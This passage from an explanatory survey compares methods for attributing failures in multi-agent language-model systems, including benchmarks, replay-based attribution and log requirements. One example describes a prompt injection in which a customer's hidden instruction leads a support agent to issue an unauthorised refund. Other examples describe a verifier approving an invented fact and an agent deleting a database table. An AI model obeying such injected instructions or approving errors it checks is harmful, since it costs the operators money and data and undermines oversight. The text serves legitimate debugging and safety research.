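If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one is the answer.

This is the but-for test applied to a single step, except that the step is replaced with a correct action rather than a no-op. It has the same trouble with redundant causes. Suppose a team of agents is reporting a company's sales in euros. At step 3 one agent opens the file for the wrong year, and at step 6 another uses the wrong exchange rate. Either error alone is enough to make the answer wrong, so correcting only one may still leave it wrong.

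The result depends on what happens after the corrected step. We could keep the later actions fixed or let the agents react. Zhang and colleagues seem to have a third option in mind, because in their definition the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

| After the corrected step | Correct the file | Correct the exchange rate | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later actions stay as recorded | Still fails | Still fails | None |
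| The agents run again | Succeeds if the rate comes out right this time | Still fails | The file, or none |
| Later actions become correct too | Succeeds | Still fails | The file |

The third option always produces an answer, but taken literally, it can blame a harmless mistake. Suppose an agent also misspelled the company's name in a heading at step 1, which did no harm. If we correct the heading and every later action, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can't intend this, since they point out that some mistakes don't lead to failure.

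In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a rule for runs that no single correction would fix. They choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when an answer can be partly right, but the sales figure is either right or wrong, so correcting one error alone doesn't reduce the failure and the two steps tie. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single right answer with a set of plausible steps and a reason for each. For the sales report, that set should contain both errors.

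### Scores on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other runs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious one, a judgment that Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

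GPT-4o then tried to find the labelled steps by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, averaged over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer. Guessing a step at random would have averaged 11.6%.

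Scores have since risen a lot. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for the task. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to turn the log into a graph showing which steps reused earlier work, and another to trace the failure back through the graph, checking each link against the log. The table gives step-level accuracy when the method has no access to the correct answer.

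| Method | Model | Algorithm-built systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time, 2025 | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, after training | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Whole log at once, 2026 | Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Influence graph, 2026 | Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement came from better models. Opus 5 reading the plain log does more than three times as well as GPT-4o did, and the graph adds another 7 to 9 points. On the hand-built system, which has only 58 runs, the graph yields four more correct answers. These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels. Nobody reran the 184 failures to check whether correcting the labelled step would have made them succeed.

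### Benchmarks with one planted error

Planting an error deliberately can make the label for the responsible step more reliable. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, built by inserting an error at one step of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

Every labeled error in such a benchmark passes the but-for test, because the run succeeded without the planted error. For the same reason, no run contains a second error that would have caused the failure by itself. A method could score 100% on Who&When Pro and still have no way of handling redundant errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution on them is already "nearly saturated".

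Planted errors can also be easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that cues in Who&When Pro let a simple predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier that reads one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier does better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors and worse on natural ones, so which method looks better depends on the mix of errors.

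Natural failures are usually longer and messier. The 1,140 in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps, compared with 7.5 in Who&When Pro.

A failed run may also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. For each failure, they looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state, and they found one in only 66 of 596 cases.

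In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer over to a human, while the task was still possible. It could have carried on at any of several steps. Naagarajan and Streif follow the convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up, which comes at or near the end.

As a result, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data without reading the log. On failures where replay confirms a decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that doesn't read the log. On failures where the agent gave up, the methods they tested do no better than that rule, although several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

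### When a verifier misses the error

Many agent teams include a verifier that checks the others' work. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact at step 4, the verifier approves it at step 6, and the final answer is wrong. Correcting either step would have made the answer right, so both pass the but-for test. Who&When's rule selects the earlier step, which makes the researcher responsible.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, each labeled with the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, the paper treats the run as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it, so the responsible step is the verifier's and not the one where the mistake was made.

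This assumes that the verifier would have caught the error if it had done its job, which is reasonable if it had the source but not if it saw only the researcher's summary. The rule also moves the blame whenever someone adds another check. With a second verifier at step 8, the run is still recoverable after step 6, so the first verifier is no longer to blame. A developer could therefore clear every earlier agent of blame by putting one careless verifier at the end.

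The rule makes a different assumption about backups that would cause the same harm, which is that they could have failed. In the command version of the database case, suppose nobody can restore a deleted table. If B's command might have failed to run, the loss became inevitable when A deleted the table at 10:02, so the rule correctly selects A's deletion. If B's command was certain to run, the loss was inevitable from the start. The rule then wrongly selects step 1, when A connected to the database, because that is the earliest step at which every possible continuation ends in failure.

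*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which a later step repairs the mistake. It assigns the mistake no responsibility, which seems right if the run then fails for another reason.

These conventions affect how well a method appears to work. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Who&When benchmark, attribution methods often wrongly blame late verifiers, because upstream mistakes first become visible at those steps. Some of those answers could be correct under TraceElephant's rule. A developer should therefore check which rule a benchmark uses before choosing a method by its score.

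### Redrawing a step and running forward

*Causal Agent Replay* finds the responsible step by rerunning the agent rather than relying on anyone's reading of the log. For each step, the software redraws the step from the same policy, runs the agent forward many times and records how often the run ends badly. It compares each rate with the original run, using a confidence interval to allow for the limited number of repeats, and chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero.

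Shah illustrates this rule with a customer-support agent. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the decision often prevents the refund. Redrawing the step that issues the refund doesn't help much, because that step only carries out the decision, and redrawing the confirmation changes nothing, because the money has already gone.

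Redrawing the harmless order look-up also prevents some refunds, because the agent then makes the refund decision again. We saw the same problem when we redrew the step where A opened a log file. Choosing the latest step with a clear effect avoids this problem, because that step is the last point where a new choice could still have prevented the failure.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the rule found that step.

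The rule can return only one step, so for failures that need two errors together, Shah estimated each step's Shapley value instead. In the test, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each, and about 0 for the third.

### When either of two errors is enough

Shah's test doesn't cover redundant errors, but we can work out what the same method would do with them. The numbers in this part are our own. We assume that each error in the earlier sales report example recurs with probability 0.3 when the agent redraws the step.

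If we redraw only the exchange rate, the file is still wrong, so the report fails every time. If we redraw the choice of file, the agents continue from there and choose the exchange rate again. The report is then right only if both choices are right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the failure rate falls to 0.51.

The next table compares this with a case where the run fails only if both errors occur.

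| | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the original run | 1 | 1 |
| After redrawing the second step | 1 | 0.3 |
| After redrawing the first step, and so the second | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Latest step with a clear effect | First | Second |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.245 | 0.455 |

When either error alone is enough to spoil the report, the rule attributes the failure only to the first, even though neither error preempted the other. If the developer fixes only the choice of file, the wrong exchange rate can still spoil the report, which will fail 30% of the time.

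The Shapley values treat the two errors alike, which is better here. They add up to only 0.49 because the report had a 0.51 chance of failing even if the agents redrew both steps. But equal shares would be wrong for two delete commands if the first removed the table and the second found nothing to remove. The latest-step rule would correctly blame the first command, but only by coincidence, because it doesn't use the fact that the second removed nothing.

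Redrawing the first error lowers the failure rate only if the second error might not recur. If it recurs with probability r, the failure rate after the redraw is 0.3 + 0.7r.

| Chance that the second error recurs | Failure rate after redrawing the first |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the failure rate is 0.93, there is about a 23% chance that all 20 repeats will fail and the investigator will see no effect. If the rate is 1, there is no effect to see because every repeat will fail.

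The last row is the stand-down version of the database case. If A's step is redrawn and A doesn't delete the table, B finds it on its list and deletes it. Redrawing B's step changes nothing, because A has already deleted the table. Redrawing any single step leaves the table deleted, so the rule identifies nobody, although A deleted it. A more reliable backup therefore makes the actual cause harder to find.

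Besides redrawing or forcing an action, Shah's software can replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. An investigator could force B to do nothing, as in the original run, and then redraw A's action. If A repeats the deletion 30% of the time, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3, and A's step shows a clear effect. This procedure applies Halpern's modified test to real software, holding B's inaction fixed.

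### Replaying with a corrected action

AgenTracer replaces the original action with a correct one instead of sampling a new one. For each failed run, it gives a language model the log, any error messages and the right answer. The model goes through the steps in order, proposing a small correction to each, and the system runs again from that step. The search stops at the first step whose correction makes the run succeed, and AgenTracer labels that step as the responsible one.

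This search selects the earliest step whose correction prevents the failure, whereas Shah's rule selects the latest. When the failure depends on both errors, AgenTracer would therefore label the first and Shah's rule the second. Both are but-for causes, so neither answer is wrong, but a developer who sees only one might miss an easier place to fix the problem.

In the sales report example, if the exchange rate error has the same 0.3 chance of recurring, correcting the file makes the run succeed 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the search then tries correcting the exchange rate instead, which fails because the file is still wrong. No step qualifies, so the run gets no label and is left out of the training data. If the exchange rate error always recurs, the run is never labeled. AgenTracer also creates examples by inserting errors into successful runs, but the resulting failures each have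 a single cause too. The training data therefore contains few failures in which either of two errors would have been enough.

A correction can also do more than fix a mistake. The model proposing it has access to the answer, so it might add a useful hint to an early step that contained no mistake. That step would then pass the test for the same reason that opening a log file passed when the alternative was locking the table. The model is instructed to propose a minimal correction that doesn't reveal the whole solution, but it has to judge what counts as minimal.

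In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting a single step rescues a failed run. They tried three small corrections at each candidate step in failed runs on mathematics, programming, web research and medical questions. At least one correction rescued 555 of 1,299 runs, or 43%. They reran the code for the programming tasks but predicted the outcome for the others, which account for 354 of the 555 rescues.

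Redundancy doesn't explain all of the other 57%. In some, the model may not have found the right correction, and Bonagiri and colleagues attribute many failures in web research to information the agent never retrieved. Still, a developer who corrects one step at a time should expect to find no responsible step in many runs.

#### Correcting two things at once

The obvious next method is to correct steps in pairs. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on simulated payments in which a program lost money because messages between financial systems arrived late, twice or not at all. Seventy of the episodes contained two planted faults, each enough to cause the loss on its own.

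Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in none of these 70 episodes, while searching for the smallest group of messages whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all of them. The search took little computation because no group needed more than two messages. The programs always responded the same way to the same messages, so one rerun was enough to test each repair. With language models, every pair would need many reruns.

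A search like this finds joint causes in the sense of Halpern's modified definition. It would find A's and B's delete commands as a pair but, like the loop that removes backups, wouldn't show which command removed the table.

### Judging from the log alone

Most methods ask a language model which correction would have saved the run and accept its answer without rerunning anything. Xia and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. The first is that it takes less time and money. On the hand-built part of Who&When, their method took 315 seconds and cost $0.15, while AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20, including training. Once trained, AgenTracer also reads only the log. The second reason is that replays can be unstable, because changing one step changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents.

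The second reason is less convincing. If a correction rescues the run in only some replays, the variation comes from the system, and the developer can measure it by repeating the replay. A single confident answer from a judge doesn't show this uncertainty.

Judging from the log may work well when each error leads visibly to the next. It is harder when there is a backup, because the judge has to work out what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. In the sales report case, a careful reader could notice both errors. In the stand-down version of the database case, the log might contain only one suspicious action, A's deletion. A judge would probably correctly name it as the cause, but might also wrongly conclude that the table would have survived without A.

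Reading the log and rerunning the system work best together. Chen and colleagues had an agent read the log, propose likely steps and then rerun the system from those points to check them. When the agent had access to the correct answer, this raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps partly because TraceElephant's labels are based on the agents' assigned roles, which a replay doesn't reveal.

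### What the log must contain

Both kinds of method depend on what the logs contain. Who&When's logs include what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from such logs. When they removed the agents' inputs from their own logs, accuracy at identifying the responsible step fell from 30% to 19%. It fell to 17% when they also removed the description of the system and its agents.

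*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) examines the related question of whether a log lets a reader distinguish where an error began from where it first became visible. An agent that invents a figure may write the same sentence as one that passes on a wrong figure it was given, but a reader can tell them apart by checking their inputs.

To rerun a step, an investigator needs the same model and settings, as well as the agent's complete state just before the step, including its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. Even then, a hosted model may not repeat its original action, so Shah's software reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. A model running locally with a fixed random seed reproduced its actions exactly.

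The log also has to include the raw result of every tool call, since only the results distinguish A's delete command from B's. If the tools change a system outside the agent, a replay needs a copy of that system as it was at the time. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools because an investigator can't repeatedly delete the live customer table.

The log should also record messages that never arrived. In one of Sharma's examples, a customer's payment goes through, but the confirmation message is lost. The agent checks twice, sees nothing and closes the case, so the customer never receives the goods. A method that can change only the agent's actions must attribute the loss to one of them. In Sharma's tests, such a method attributed the loss to the agent in every episode where a message fault had caused it.

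Entries about agents that did nothing are the hardest to get, because an agent that stands down may leave no trace. For the stand-down version of the database case, the log would need at least the following.

| Entry | What it allows the investigator to do |
|---|---|
| A's full state just before 10:02 | Redraw or replace the deletion |
| A copy of the database from just before 10:02 | Run the agents forward safely |
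| The result of A's command | Confirm that it removed the table |
| The list of tables B saw at 10:04 | See what B based its decision on |
| B's rule, "delete the table if it is on the list" | Work out what B would have done without A |
| An entry at 10:05 saying that B stood down because the table was missing | Hold B's inaction fixed, or let B react |

The reason in the last entry shows whether B was a backup. If B stood down because the table was missing, it was a backup, and stopping A alone would not have saved the table. If someone had switched off B's clean-up and B stood down for that reason, there was no backup, and A's deletion passes the plain but-for test.
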